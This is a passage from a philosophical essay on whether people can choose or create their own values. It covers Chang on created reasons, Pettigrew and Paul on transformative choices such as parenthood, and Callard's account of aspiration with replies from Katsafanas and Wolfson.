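If people can create reasons, perhaps they can justify anything they like. *Are intentions reasons?* (Broome, 2001) raises this *bootstrapping* objection to the view that intentions are reasons. If they were, a person could make an unjustified act obligatory just by deciding to do it. Chang agrees that intentions don't create reasons in this way. Intending to cut off your thumb at noon gives you no reason to do it. But why would *committing* yourself to cutting it off be any different? Chang discusses a similar objection that Jerry Cohen made to Christine Korsgaard, who traces all practical reasons to the will. Cohen asked what would stop a Mafioso from willing himself a conclusive reason to shoot off his rival's kneecaps.

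Chang answers that given reasons take priority. People can create reasons only when their given reasons have run out, which happens when the options are on a par, or when the given reasons favour one option but there is no definite fact about how strongly. In the second kind of case, a created reason cannot reverse what the given reasons favour. Suppose you are a cancer researcher close to developing a vaccine, and donating a kidney to Harry would damage your ability to finish it. Your given reasons favour keeping the kidney, though not by any definite amount. You can commit yourself to Harry and create a reason to give it to him, but you will still have most reason to keep it. Likewise, the Mafioso has most reason not to shoot, whatever he wills.

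This limit answers the worry that people could justify anything they liked. If the student's two options are on a par, he can give himself most reason to stay with his mother or most reason to go to England, but he can't make it right to betray the resistance for money.

But Chang's view still has an uncomfortable consequence. She accepts that the Mafioso may have more reason to shoot if he has committed himself to it. She also suggests that a woman's commitment to a violent husband reduces her reason to leave him, though she still has most reason to leave. Chang thinks this might help explain why the woman stays. But we could explain that by her feelings and beliefs, without conceding that her commitment counts in favour of staying.

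### When the given reasons are in question

To apply Chang's limit, we need to know what a person's given reasons are. This is fairly easy for the woman choosing a career, because excitement and security are both good for her on any plausible view. But Nora's two ideal selves disagree about what counts as a reason. The altruist thinks Nora has a reason to help strangers, while the egoist thinks she has one only if helping them would benefit her.

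Chang allows that given reasons may come from normative facts or from facts about what would satisfy a person's desires. If the welfare of strangers gives Nora a reason whatever anyone wants, the egoist is mistaken, and Nora can't change that by committing herself to egoism. She might still commit herself to a career or a cause that the normative facts leave open. In this case Chang's limit works as she intended, but it relies on a standard that binds Nora whether or not she accepts it, and an idealizing subjectivist can't appeal to such a standard.

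If Nora's given reasons instead depend on her present desires, they favour altruism, and the limit means she can't override them by an act of will. She would then be applying a standard she already had, as in premise 3 of the trilemma. If her given reasons depend on what an ideal self would want, she can't identify them until she knows which ideal self has authority. She can't settle that by checking whether her given reasons have run out, since they may have run out according to one ideal self but not the other.

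For Chang, options are on a par only with respect to something, such as how good they would be as careers for a particular person. So to judge that the altruist and the egoist are themselves on a par, Nora would need some respect in which to compare them. If she compared them by how much good they would do for other people, the altruist would win, and if she compared them by how well they would look after Nora, the egoist probably would. To balance these considerations, she would need a view about how much each matters, and the two selves disagree about that. If she has no such view, the selves are incomparable, and on Chang's account she can only plump for one.

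Chang's account helps Greenie more. If her present values support conservation and marine biology in very different ways, and neither life is better by those values, she can commit herself to one life rather than choose arbitrarily. Her values rule out the terrorist's life if they include any serious concern for the people she would kill.

Even Greenie's protection may not last if her given reasons depend on what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between a cautious conservation charity and a more militant group that breaks the law but never hurts anyone, and the two are on a par given her present values. She commits to the militants, and after some years among them she cares less about the safety of people who run power stations. She then has to choose between peaceful protest and sabotage that might injure someone. Her former desires would have ruled out the sabotage, but given her new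 ones the two are on a par. She could go on like this until she reached the terrorist's life. She would have stayed within Chang's limit at every step, because her own commitments had helped to move it.

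## Decisions that change the values by which they are judged

Greenie's desires changed as a side effect of her choices, and she may not have noticed. But people sometimes know in advance that a choice will change what they want. Suppose Ines is deciding whether to have a child. She would rather not, but she has watched reluctant friends become parents and then value parenthood above almost everything else, and she expects that she would too. Should she decide by her current values or by those she would have as a parent?

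### Expected utility with changing values

According to standard decision theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Utilities are numbers that represent how much she values each outcome. Suppose a walker thinks there is a 40% chance of rain. She values a walk with an umbrella at 7 whatever the weather, a dry walk without one at 10, and a soaking at 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6, so she should take it. In general, the expected utility of an act *a* is

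V(*a*) = Σ P(*s*, given *a*) × U(*a* and *s*),

where the sum covers every possible state of the world *s*, P is how likely she thinks that state is if she does *a*, and U is how much she values the result.

This formula has only one utility function, U. That works for the walker, who will dislike getting wet as much in an hour as she does now. But suppose Ines now values childlessness at 6 and parenthood at 2, and would value parenthood at 9 and childlessness at 1 if she had a child. If she stayed childless, her values would not change. Childlessness has the higher expected utility if we use her present values, and parenthood does if we use the values she would have as a parent. The formula doesn't specify which to use.

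In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) argues that someone in Ines's position should not decide by her present utilities alone. One objection is that if Ines cares how her later self will feel, that concern is one of her present values, so the formula already includes it. Pettigrew accepts that this would be right if utilities merely summarized which options a person prefers, but he thinks they measure how strongly she wants things. Ines wants some things now and would want others later, and she still has to work out how both should affect her decision. Pettigrew also thinks that a person who always decided by her present values would be parochial, since it should sometimes be rational to escape them.

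Ullmann-Margalit doubted that decision theory was suited to such cases. *Big Decisions* compares the theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for subatomic particles or the largest objects in space. Decision theory similarly works for middle-sized decisions, while the smallest are made by picking and the largest by what she called opting. She contrasted opting with being converted and with drifting. Greenie seems to have drifted into her new values, whereas Ines would be opting, because she knows that the decision will change her. Ullmann-Margalit's advice to take small, reversible steps doesn't help Ines much, since she can't have a child provisionally.

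### What Ines cannot know

We have assumed that Ines can say how much she would value being a parent. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that she can't in *Transformative Experience* (2014) and *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015). An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it. Paul's model is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows everything science can tell her about colour, but she doesn't learn what it is like to see red until she leaves the room. An experience is *personally transformative* if it radically changes what it is like to be the person who has it, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative, but Paul thinks having a first child is usually both.

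Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally on the basis of what having a child would be like, Ines must be able to say at least roughly how good or bad it would be for her.
2. How good or bad it would be depends on what it is like to have a child of her own, including the feelings and desires this would cause.
3. She can't know what it is like until she has a child.
4. So she can't assign even a rough value to it.
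5. So she can't rationally choose to have a child on this basis, or rationally choose to remain childless on it.

The conclusion applies only to choices made on this basis. A farmer who has children because he needs more workers could choose rationally, but Paul thinks few people now decide that way.

Paul argues that decision theorists' rules for people who know very little don't help here. A cautious diner in an unfamiliar restaurant might choose the option whose worst result is least bad, and order steak rather than an odd seafood dish. She can do this because she has eaten good and bad meals like these before. Someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can't compare its worst result with marmalade's. Listing "delicious" and "disgusting" as the possible results doesn't help, because she doesn't know how intense either would be.

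The step from the third claim to the fourth seems the weakest. Ines might be able to estimate how much she would value something without knowing what it is like. Most of us are confident that we would hate being buried alive. Paul could reply that we have been frightened and short of breath before, whereas having a child resembles nothing Ines has experienced. Paul thinks looking after a niece is not similar enough, and people who dislike other people's children often love their own. This shows that Ines could easily be wrong about parenthood, but not that she can learn nothing about it from looking after her niece.

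### Discovery and testimony

In her book, Paul proposes that people facing such decisions should ask whether they want to discover what the new experience is like. Someone who has never eaten durian, which many people love and many others hate, can't know whether she would enjoy it, but she can know whether she wants to find out. Similarly, Ines could have a child because she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become, or remain childless because she doesn't want to find out.

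Pettigrew objects that this proposal ignores most of what matters. Ines can make the discovery only by having a child, so the possible outcomes are the same as before. Their value to her still depends on everything else she cares about, including what it would be like to be a parent. If she may leave all of this out because she can't assess one part of it, he asks, why not leave out only that part, or decide by moral considerations alone?

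The proposal also does little to help someone choose between two unfamiliar lives. Ines would make discoveries whether she became a mother or a nun. If she is more curious about motherhood, that curiosity is a value she already has. Nora already knows that the novel would turn her into an egoist. She may be curious about what that would be like, but then she would be deciding whether to satisfy her curiosity even though other people would be worse off.

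Another reply to Paul is that Ines could ask parents. They can't teach her what parenthood is like, but she may only need to know how much they value it. Pettigrew suggests that she treat her own future utility as something she is uncertain about, like the weather. In his simplified example, 30% of parents value parenthood at −12, 60% value it at 3, and 10% value it at 10. If Ines had no reason to think she was unlike them, parenthood would have an expected utility for her of

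(0.3 × −12) + (0.6 × 3) + (0.1 × 10) = −0.8.

She could then compare this with the value of remaining childless, provided she measured both on the same scale.

Paul thinks that a person who decided on the basis of research alone would be alienated from her decision. Her article describes Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one solely because research suggests that parents tend to be less satisfied with their lives. It seems bizarre for Sally to give her own feelings no weight. Paul grants that the findings on parents' satisfaction are mixed, and she thinks they can't yet be used to predict how people with a particular psychology would fare.

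Pettigrew replies that Ines would be consulting other parents for evidence about what *she* would value, unlike someone who adopts the moral opinions of the majority instead of forming her own. This seems right, and it also explains what is wrong with Sally's decision. Sally has ignored her lifelong wish for a child, which is also evidence about what she would value.

Sarah Moss has a different objection to relying on statistics. Ines may not be able to rule out that parents like her, with similar jobs and families, value parenthood quite differently from parents in general. Moss thinks Ines's estimate then isn't knowledge, and so can't give her a reason to act. But as Pettigrew points out, a doctor who knows a treatment works for 98% of patients would face the same difficulty, so the problem, if it is one, isn't peculiar to transformative experiences.

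Testimony from parents can therefore answer much of Paul's argument, but it comes from people whose values parenthood has already changed. If Ines learns that she would rate parenthood at 9 after having a child, she still has to decide whether that rating should count for more than the 2 she gives it now.

### Judging a life from within it

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who knows that he will prefer being single if he marries and prefer being married if he stays single. In discussing Paul, Bykvist separates the problem of which self to consult from the problem of not knowing what a new life would be like. Pettigrew's example of Cheragh shows how such a reversal of preferences could come about. Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't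 bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had written it.

Ines is in the opposite position. She would be glad of her choice whether or not she had a child, so both choices are self-ratifying, and her later approval can't help her choose.

Bykvist's solution is to count only how a person feels about a life while leading it. Suppose the man would value marriage at 4 and single life at 5 if he were married, but marriage at 8 and single life at 3 if he were single. The 5 and the 8 do not count, because each is his view of a life he would not be leading. The comparison is between the 4 he would give marriage as a married man and the 3 he would give single life as a single man. He should therefore marry, even though he will then wish he were single.

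If we count only how Ines would feel once she was settled in each life, she should have a child, because 9 is more than 6. This is plausible as advice about what would be good for her, but Pettigrew describes a case in which a later self's satisfaction seems a poor guide. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but if she waits three months there will be no such risk. A child conceived later would be a different child, so if she conceived now and came to love her child, she would prefer having had that child to having had any other. She might be equally attached to either child, but almost everyone would think she should wait.

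Bykvist's subject is also prudence, or what a person should do for her own sake. Nora might be happier as an egoist, but that would not answer her objection as an altruist.

Changing preferences cause further problems even when we consider only a person's own good. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that we risk incoherence if we say both that a person's preferences determine what is *better* for her and that her desires determine what is *good* for her. Suppose a bachelor likes being single but would prefer to be married, though he would hate marriage if he married. His preferences as a bachelor would make marriage better for him than his single life, which is already good for him, but his desires as a husband would make marriage bad for him.

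### A weighted sum

Before giving his own solution, Pettigrew considers the view that people's values never really change. Someone who prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays values the pleasure of eating on both days, and only its source changes. Pettigrew's brother, who hated broccoli, once refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke works because by then he would enjoy it. On this view, Ines should choose whichever life would give her more of what she would want while living it. But Pettigrew thinks this makes it too easy to abandon one's values. If Ines would accept any change that left her better satisfied, it is hard to see in what sense she values anything now.

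Next, Pettigrew considers whether Ines should decide by what she wants to want. On this view, which he thinks Ullmann-Margalit came close to holding, Ines should have a child if she wishes she were someone who wanted one. Like Carlsmith, he sees no reason why such wishes should always take priority over other desires. He adds that these wishes often change along with the other desires. A mother may be glad to be someone who values motherhood, just as she was once glad to be someone who didn't.

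Finally, an objectivist could say that apparent changes in people's values are really changes in their beliefs about what is valuable. Ines would then have to decide whether having a child would make her a better or worse judge of what is objectively valuable. Pettigrew thinks this requires an implausibly extreme form of objectivism.

Pettigrew proposes that we treat a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. This resembles Horne's suggestion that ideal selves might vote, except that these selves are not idealized and the strength of their desires matters. For each option, Ines considers how much each self who would exist if she took it would value the result, then takes a weighted average of these utilities. If she is uncertain what will happen, she uses her present beliefs to set the probabilities. Pettigrew doesn't average her beliefs over time because all her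 selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can object if she relies on her best present estimate, though they could object if she ignored what they wanted.

We can leave out Ines's past selves to keep the sum simple. Let *w* be the weight she gives her present self, so that 1 − *w* is the weight she gives her future self.

Calculation: whether Ines should have a child

- Parenthood: 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*
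- Childlessness: 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6

Parenthood wins when 9 − 7*w* is greater than 6, which is when *w* is less than 3/7, or about 0.43.

| Weight on present self | Parenthood | Childlessness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | Have a child |
| 0.25 | 7.25 | 6 | Have a child |
| 3/7 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6 | Remain childless |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | Remain childless |

The sum leaves out the parent's low opinion of childlessness, because the parent would not exist if Ines remained childless. In this respect Pettigrew's rule agrees with Bykvist's principle, and he says that Bykvist's article comes closest to what he is trying to do. But Pettigrew also lets Ines give weight to what she wants before her values change. If she gives equal weight to her two selves, she should remain childless, even though she would be more satisfied as a parent.

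Counting Ines's past values could change the result. Suppose she valued parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 3 in her twenties. If she gives that past self a weight of 0.3, her present self 0.4 and her future self 0.3, parenthood scores 5.9 and childlessness scores 5.1. If she ignored the past self and kept the other two weights in the same proportion, childlessness would score 6 and parenthood 5.

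A future self with any weight at all will decide the outcome if it values something strongly enough. With a weight of 0.9 on Ines's present self, parenthood would still score higher if she would come to value it at more than 42. This is worrying if the choice is instead whether to join a cult whose members are ecstatic about belonging to it. Pettigrew's rule lets Ines give different weights to different possible future selves, so she could give the one who joins the cult almost no weight. But she would need a reason to treat that self differently from the parent, and the obvious reason is that she now thinks badly of cults.

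### Comparing one self's values with another's

We have also assumed that the utility of 2 Ines gives parenthood now and the 9 she would give it as a parent are on the same scale. But utility, like temperature, can be measured on different scales. If we halve all her utilities as a parent, she values parenthood at 4.5 and childlessness at 0.5. This describes her preferences as a parent just as well, but parenthood then scores 4.5 − 2.5*w*, which is less than 6 whatever the weights. To use the rule, Ines has to know how strongly she would want things as a parent compared with how strongly she wants things now.

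Ines also has to know where zero is on the parent's scale. This doesn't matter when we add up the preferences of a fixed group of people, because moving one person's zero changes every option's total by the same amount. But the parent exists only if Ines has a child, so moving the parent's zero changes only the score for parenthood.

Pettigrew reviews several ways to put different people's utilities on one scale. The economist John Harsanyi thought we could imagine being other people and compare how good their situations would be for them. To do this, Ines would have to compare losing her job as she is now with being a mother whose child has lost a job. Pettigrew doubts she could do so accurately, and Paul would say it was impossible. A simpler rule gives each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and each person's best outcome a utility of 1. But then a man could raise the utility of his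 lemon ice cream just by imagining worse tortures.

Pettigrew's own method relies on comparing differences. Suppose a mother remembers that she used to value living near her friends much more than living far from them. She might judge that the value she places on parenthood has since risen by as much as that difference. If she can make a similar judgment about how far the value she places on childlessness has fallen, the two judgments put her past and present utilities on one scale. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make such judgments, because they only have to compare changes and differences, not say how intense any desire is in itself.

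This seems plausible for a mother who remembers her earlier life well, though what she wants now may affect her memory of what she used to want. But Ines has to decide before she can look back, so she would again have to rely on testimony, this time other mothers' comparisons.

### Who sets the weights

Even if Ines had all the right utilities, she would still have to choose *w*. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a 2021 post on the blog Open for Debate, Pettigrew writes that a person's current self decides on behalf of all her selves, until she hands this power to the next one. She owes her future selves some weight because her decision will affect them. She may also owe some to past selves who made sacrifices for her, as the younger Ines may have done if she saved for years to bring up a child. She may give her own values a bit more weight than theirs. Pettigrew compares giving weight to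 other selves to voting against one's own narrow interests out of concern for other people.

He admits that these duties leave "a lot of wiggle room". Suppose they allow Ines to choose any weight between 0.3 and 0.6. Parenthood wins at one end and childlessness at the other, so she could rationally choose either. This is a satisfactory answer if we ask only whether her choice is permissible, but premise 1 of the trilemma requires a reason to take one option over the other. If she sets *w* at 0.6 because she is attached to her present life, she is applying a standard she already has. If she sets it at 0.3 because she would think that fair as a parent, she is relying on values that only having a child would give her. If she has no reason for either figure, she has merely picked a weight, though perhaps she could commit herself to one in Chang's sense.

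The limits of the range raise the same problem as Chang's given reasons. These limits depend on what Ines owes her other selves, and an idealizing subjectivist can't say what that is if her ideal selves disagree about it. She also might not owe her later selves what she owes other people, depending on whether these selves are all one person.

Nora would have particular trouble setting her weights. As an altruist, she might give no weight to the egoist she could become, because strangers would lose the help she now gives them. Pettigrew's sum includes only her own selves, so the strangers' welfare matters in it only to the extent that one of those selves cares about it. The egoist would not see their loss as a reason to discount her own wishes.

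## Whether a person can create her own values

Having a child would change Ines's values, whether or not she tried to change them. But people also work at changing their values. Someone who feels little at concerts may spend years learning to love classical music. In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, Agnes Callard calls this work *self-creation*. The person already existed, but she didn't yet have that value. Callard asks how the change can be the person's own doing.

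### Strawson's dilemma

The difficulty comes from Galen Strawson's argument in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) that nobody is responsible for their actions in the strong sense that could make it just to reward them in heaven or punish them in hell. How a person acts depends on what she is like, so to be responsible in this sense she would have to have chosen what she is like. But she can choose this rationally only if she already has principles to choose by, such as values and ideals. She would have to have chosen those principles too, using earlier ones, and so on without end.

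Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, as when a lazy man deliberately becomes hard-working. But he argues that whether the man tries, and how well he succeeds, depends on what he was already like, and ultimately on his heredity and upbringing. If a random event in his brain prompted the effort, he was merely lucky. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman considers the argument unsound. He thinks common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the claim that people must create themselves to be morally responsible.

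Callard adapts Strawson's argument into a dilemma that would remain even if nobody cared about responsibility:

1. A person's new values either follow rationally from values she already has or they don't.
2. If they follow, she is only working out what she was already committed to, and she creates nothing new.
3. If they don't follow, she acquires them by accident, on a whim or through outside influence. She changes, but she doesn't change herself.
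4. So nobody creates her own values.

Suppose a man who values his health comes to value exercise because it will keep him healthy. He has found a means to something he already wanted. The change would be more impressive if he had always hated exercise, but then we need to know why he didn't give up on his health instead. If he cared about his health more than he hated exercise, his new attitude still follows from his old values. If he had no reason to give up his hatred of exercise rather than his concern for his health, his new attitude is arbitrary.

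His love of exercise took him years of effort and left him a very different person, so we might still say that he created it. Callard accepts that such changes can be large, but the dilemma also applies to how he came to value his health. If we keep going back through his life, we reach a child who was in no position to create anything and, a little further back, no self at all.

The second premise of this dilemma corresponds to premise 3 of the trilemma, which is about applying a standard one already has. The third corresponds to premise 5, which is about choosing without a standard. Callard looks for her solution in premise 4, which is about a standard that the change itself would supply, and the dilemma has no corresponding premise.

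### Approving of oneself and training oneself

She first considers two more familiar accounts of how people shape themselves. In the first, a person steps back from her motives and approves of some but not others. Suppose a woman values friendship, equality and her appearance. If she asks whether her appearance is worth caring about, she is likely to say yes, partly because she already cares about it. She could ask instead whether somebody who valued only friendship and equality should care about her own appearance. But she is not that person, so the answer doesn't tell her what she should value.

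She might do better to consider all her values together. She could then conclude that caring about her appearance conflicts with her deeper commitment to equality. But Callard points out that this would only be a judgment about what she *ought* to value. Valuing something also involves feelings and motives, and people don't usually lose a feeling just by judging that they shouldn't have it.

The second account adds the missing effort, since the woman decides what to be like and then trains herself to be like that. Callard discusses Jean Hampton's story of an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown as a teenager. His parents disapproved, so he went to MIT, worked with computers in Silicon Valley and then made a lot of money on Wall Street. One day he realized that he would end up close to death without having gone to clown school, and he resigned. Resigning must have taken courage,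 but as Callard says, he had very little to learn. He had known what he wanted since he was a boy, and the story doesn't explain how he came to see the appeal of clowning.

Joseph Raz thinks people can create new reasons by embracing goals, much as they create duties by making promises. Even if a father was wrong to promise his son dangerous fireworks, he may now have a duty to provide them. Callard asks why he made the promise. If an earlier commitment led him to make it, we have to ask why he made that commitment, and if nothing did, the promise was arbitrary. We could ask the same about the commitments that Chang thinks create reasons.

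Callard doesn't object to self-training in general. A smoker who has resolved to quit should usually stick to his resolution when he wants a cigarette, because he was thinking more clearly when he made it. But a person who doesn't yet love music doesn't understand its value any better than the music lover she hopes to become, and if anything she is a worse judge of it.

### Taking a standard from a later self

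Many philosophers compare a person to Neurath's boat, which its sailors have to rebuild at sea, because we can't put all our values aside and choose new ones from a neutral position. This may suggest that people can only adjust the values they already have. Callard replies that Neurath's sailors, unlike the repairers of Theseus's ship, don't have to replace each plank with a similar one to keep the ship the same. They only have to stay on board, so they could gradually turn a rowing boat into a trireme, or even an aeroplane.

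The comparison makes large changes seem possible, but it doesn't explain why they would be more than a series of accidents. To explain that, Callard restates the two halves of the dilemma as requirements on self-creation. Her *continuity requirement* is that some of the norms that apply to one self, earlier or later, apply because of norms that apply to the other. Her *novelty requirement* is that the later self has at least one value that doesn't depend on the earlier self's values.

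These requirements seem incompatible if we assume that the earlier self sets the standards for the later one. Callard suggests instead that the later self sets the standards for the earlier one. She compares this to a dispute about whether the goodness of an action depends on the goodness of the intention behind it, or the reverse. Some followers of Kant think an action is good because the intention behind it is good. Some followers of Aristotle think good actions come first, and that an intention is good if it is the kind that people disposed to act well would have.

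Suppose Jane, a student, is trying to learn to love music. She listens to the same symphony every night until she can predict each entrance of the brass, and she thinks she is making progress. Once she loves music, she may realize that she had been waiting for the loud parts and missing everything else. On Callard's view, this later appreciation is the standard by which her earlier efforts succeeded or failed. This standard connects her earlier and later selves, so the change isn't random. Her love of music is still new, because it didn't follow from anything she valued before.

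In Callard's account, Jane's present desires and beliefs, not the music lover she hopes to become, cause her to go to concerts, and going causes her to love music. Callard distinguishes this *causal* dependence from *normative* dependence, which concerns what makes Jane's desires good or bad guides. Jane looks up to the music lover and hopes to deserve her approval, rather than acting as though she were designing this future self or giving it permission to exist.

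### A reason with two faces

Callard introduced *proleptic reasons* to answer questions such as what reason Jane has for listening to the symphony now. According to the abstract of *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), someone who acts on such a reason knows that her appreciation of a value is defective and feels the need to improve it.

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains Callard's example by comparing Jane with Brad, who takes the same music class. Both want a good grade. Brad would be happy to get one without learning to appreciate music, but Jane would reject any method of study that had this result. Still, Jane has to push herself in ways that someone who loved music wouldn't. She promises herself chocolate to get through a long piece, pinches herself to stay awake at concerts, and arranges to meet a friend there so that she won't see a film instead.

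Jane would sound like Brad if she said she was listening for the sake of her grade, but she would overstate her love of music if she said she was listening because music is valuable for its own sake. Callard thinks Jane has one reason with two "faces". The near face is whatever already appeals to her, such as the grade or the chocolate, and the far face is the value of music as she will appreciate it if she succeeds.

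Jane can't fully say why she is taking the class, whereas someone whose goal is merely vague can still explain what she does for it. Someone may want an entertaining evening without knowing whether to go dancing or stay in with a film, but she knows she is finishing her work this afternoon because it would spoil the evening either way. Jane also can't leave the matter to an expert, as a patient can leave his cure to a doctor, because the point is for her to appreciate music herself. She relies on her teacher as a child learning to ride a bicycle relies on the adult holding the saddle, and she needs less help as she improves.

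Callard argues that we can't explain what guides Jane by the value of music alone, though that value already exists and leaving out her later self may seem simpler. Pinching yourself at a concert is normally a sign that you don't appreciate the music. We can see Jane's pinching as a response to the value of music only because she is trying to become someone who can listen without pinching herself.

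This shows that we have to mention the later Jane to understand what the present one is doing, but not that the later Jane makes the effort worthwhile. Similarly, we can't understand a man's knee exercises without mentioning the healthy knee he is working towards, but he has reason to do them because being able to walk is good, and his recovered self didn't make it good.

### Whether ordinary reasons would do

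Katsafanas doubts that we need a new kind of reason to explain cases like Jane's. He used to detest running and wanted to stop the whole time, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. He tried to make himself enjoy it, and eventually he did. Running became easier, and he discovered pleasures he hadn't noticed, such as persisting despite the pain. At each stage he had ordinary reasons to run, and these changed and multiplied over time.

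Katsafanas isn't persuaded by the two faces either. A good athlete wants opponents who might beat him, and he also wants to win. Together these amount to wanting opponents who are challenging but beatable, and nobody finds that mysterious. Difficulty alone wouldn't satisfy him, since he could get that by putting rocks in his socks, and neither would beating children. Jane can't explain herself, but Katsafanas points out that people rarely understand their goals completely. A man may know that he is arguing with a friend about who was at fault without knowing that he is also jealous of him. Jane can at least say that music seems valuable to her, that people she respects love it, and that she would like to understand why.

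Callard could answer that the running example fits Strawson's dilemma well. Katsafanas wanted to enjoy running because he liked fresh air and challenges, so to that extent he was serving values he already had. The pleasure of mastering his own fatigue was new, but he seems not to have expected it.

Callard would find it harder to give this answer to Wolfson (2024), who complains in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that she credits aspirants with a partial grasp of a value but treats them as if they had none. Her music student never seems to enjoy any music. Wolfson imagines a different student, who has heard a piece that moved her, or one that baffled and intrigued her, and then read a critic who had obviously heard more in it than she had. Asked why she is taking the class, she can say that music interests her and she wants to find out what she is missing. There is nothing wrong with this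 answer, though she will have a fuller one later. When her enthusiasm fades, she mostly tries to remember what drew her to music, and doesn't depend on chocolate to keep going.

Wolfson's student seems to escape the dilemma without relying on her future self. Her first enjoyment of one piece doesn't commit her to loving late Beethoven, so she isn't just working out the implications of what she already values. But she doesn't come to love it by accident either, because her enjoyment leads her to keep listening. If this is right, the claim that people can partly appreciate a value is much more important to Callard's account than the claim that later selves have authority over earlier ones.

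Neither account makes people responsible for themselves in Strawson's sense. Wolfson thinks the original attraction has to come from outside, and he quotes Callard as admitting that aspiration begins before the aspirant has any control over it. The aspirant may, for example, have grown up in a house with a piano. But what she then does about the attraction can still be her own work.

### Learning and deciding

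Callard thinks of the decision to change oneself as one event within a longer process of learning. According to John Schwenkler's review in The Philosophers' Magazine, one of the assumptions she argues against is that deliberation ends in a simple decision to be changed, after which the change runs its course. Before Ines decides whether to have a child, she might spend weekends with her nieces, talk to her mother about raising children, and begin to see something in family life that she hadn't noticed before. Callard thinks an aspirant like Ines tries to decide as she would if she could wait until she knew the value fully. She can do this only imperfectly, but she isn't choosing blindly between two selves, as Paul's argument may suggest she is.

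Wolfson replies that Callard's examples are too varied for her account of gradual learning to fit them all. Jane can drop out of her class after three weeks with only a blemish on her record. Ines can practise by looking after other people's children, but she can always hand them back. Many parents also say they changed the instant they met their newborn child, which is hard to describe as gradual learning. So Callard's account seems to fit the love of music better than parenthood.

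Where it does fit, it gives us a reason to reject premise 4 of the trilemma, which says that a standard supports a selection only after the selection has supplied it. Jane will fully have the standard she relies on only if she succeeds, but she already has some of it, and that can guide her now. Premise 2 leaves out this possibility. This also distinguishes Jane from the victim of a brainwasher, who has no inkling beforehand of what he will later admire.

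Nora's altruism overrides her other values, however, while Jane's love of music might always have to compete with her other interests. Jane could stop going to concerts if she found she was neglecting her friends. Callard doesn't think aspiration has to be so modest. People may pursue a half-understood value without first checking that it fits with their other values, and it may take them away from much of what they now care about. In principle, then, someone could aspire to a new ultimate standard, though she might have an inkling of more than one.

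### Later selves who disagree

Suppose Nora half understands what egoists see in their way of life. They pursue their projects wholeheartedly and never feel guilty about a holiday. But her own generosity is often dutiful, so she also suspects there is more to caring about other people than she has appreciated. She could aspire to become an egoist or a more loving altruist. If she stops feeling guilty about strangers, the egoist would call this progress and the altruist would call it a relapse. Each later self can provide a standard for judging Nora's efforts to become that self, but neither standard settles which self she should work towards.

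Callard does describe the aspirant as torn between the outlook she is trying to acquire and the one she is trying to leave, and she holds that people resolve such conflicts by aspiring. But as Wolfson notes, Callard acknowledges at the end of the book that she hasn't explained how a person comes to side with one outlook against the other. Wolfson considers this omission much more serious than Callard does, and it is certainly serious for Nora, because that is what she needs help with.

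She could sensibly try living each way for a while to see which inkling grew stronger, but the way she tried first would affect how she judged the other. After a year of guilt-free holidays, for example, she might find the altruist's concerns tiresome.

### Aspiring to something worthless

Callard can rule out some later selves. According to Wolfson, she denies that anyone can aspire to become a mobster, because that life has no value for a person to learn. Yet an apprentice mobster's efforts resemble Jane's in many ways. He may feel clumsy and ignorant, look up to older criminals and hope to earn their respect. Wolfson thinks Callard can distinguish him from Jane only by assuming that some things really are valuable and others aren't, whatever people come to value.

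On this assumption, the later self no longer seems to be the source of the standard. The mature mobster would approve of his younger self's efforts just as warmly as the music lover would approve of Jane's. If only her approval counts, the difference must lie in crime and music, not in the two later selves. Callard therefore appears to need a proposal she rejected, that Jane takes her guidance from the value of music itself.

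A realist about value can accept this and tell Nora that the egoist and the altruist can't both have learned something, and that she should try to find out which of them has. An idealizing subjectivist can't, because even if aspiration is a good idealization procedure, Nora could aspire in either direction, and he would still have to choose between the results.

### Aspirants who never arrive

Callard says that an aspirant's efforts can be fully justified only at the end of the process. But suppose Jane dies a month before she would have begun to love music. The music lover who was supposed to provide the standard for her efforts never exists. Yet it would be strange to conclude that Jane had no good reason to attend her classes, or that she couldn't have been doing well or badly at them.

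Jane has more than one ideal self, since another teacher might have turned her into a quite different music lover. To judge her by the self she would have become, we would have to say which training counts. Carlsmith raised this problem for idealization procedures in general.

The standard might instead come from people who already love music. Jane's teacher can tell her that she is missing the melody. Katsafanas observes that all of Callard's aspirants have models like this, and that Callard doesn't seem to discuss anyone who aspires to a value nobody else holds. This answer works well for Jane, because people who know a lot about music agree about many of the mistakes beginners make. It helps Nora less, because she could find admirable teachers of altruism and persuasive teachers of egoism. Like Sartre's student choosing among priests, she would largely determine the advice she got by choosing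 whom to ask.

Other people fail because they stop trying, or never quite started. In Plato's *Symposium*, the ambitious young Alcibiades is ashamed of his life whenever he listens to Socrates, but goes back to his old ways as soon as he leaves him. Callard treats him as an aspirant who is irrational because he is still pursuing honour, and she blames him for not aspiring enough. Wolfson doubts that he is an aspirant at all, because despite his shame he has no taste for philosophy. Alcibiades offers Socrates sex in exchange for wisdom, and sulks when Socrates suggests that they think things through together instead.

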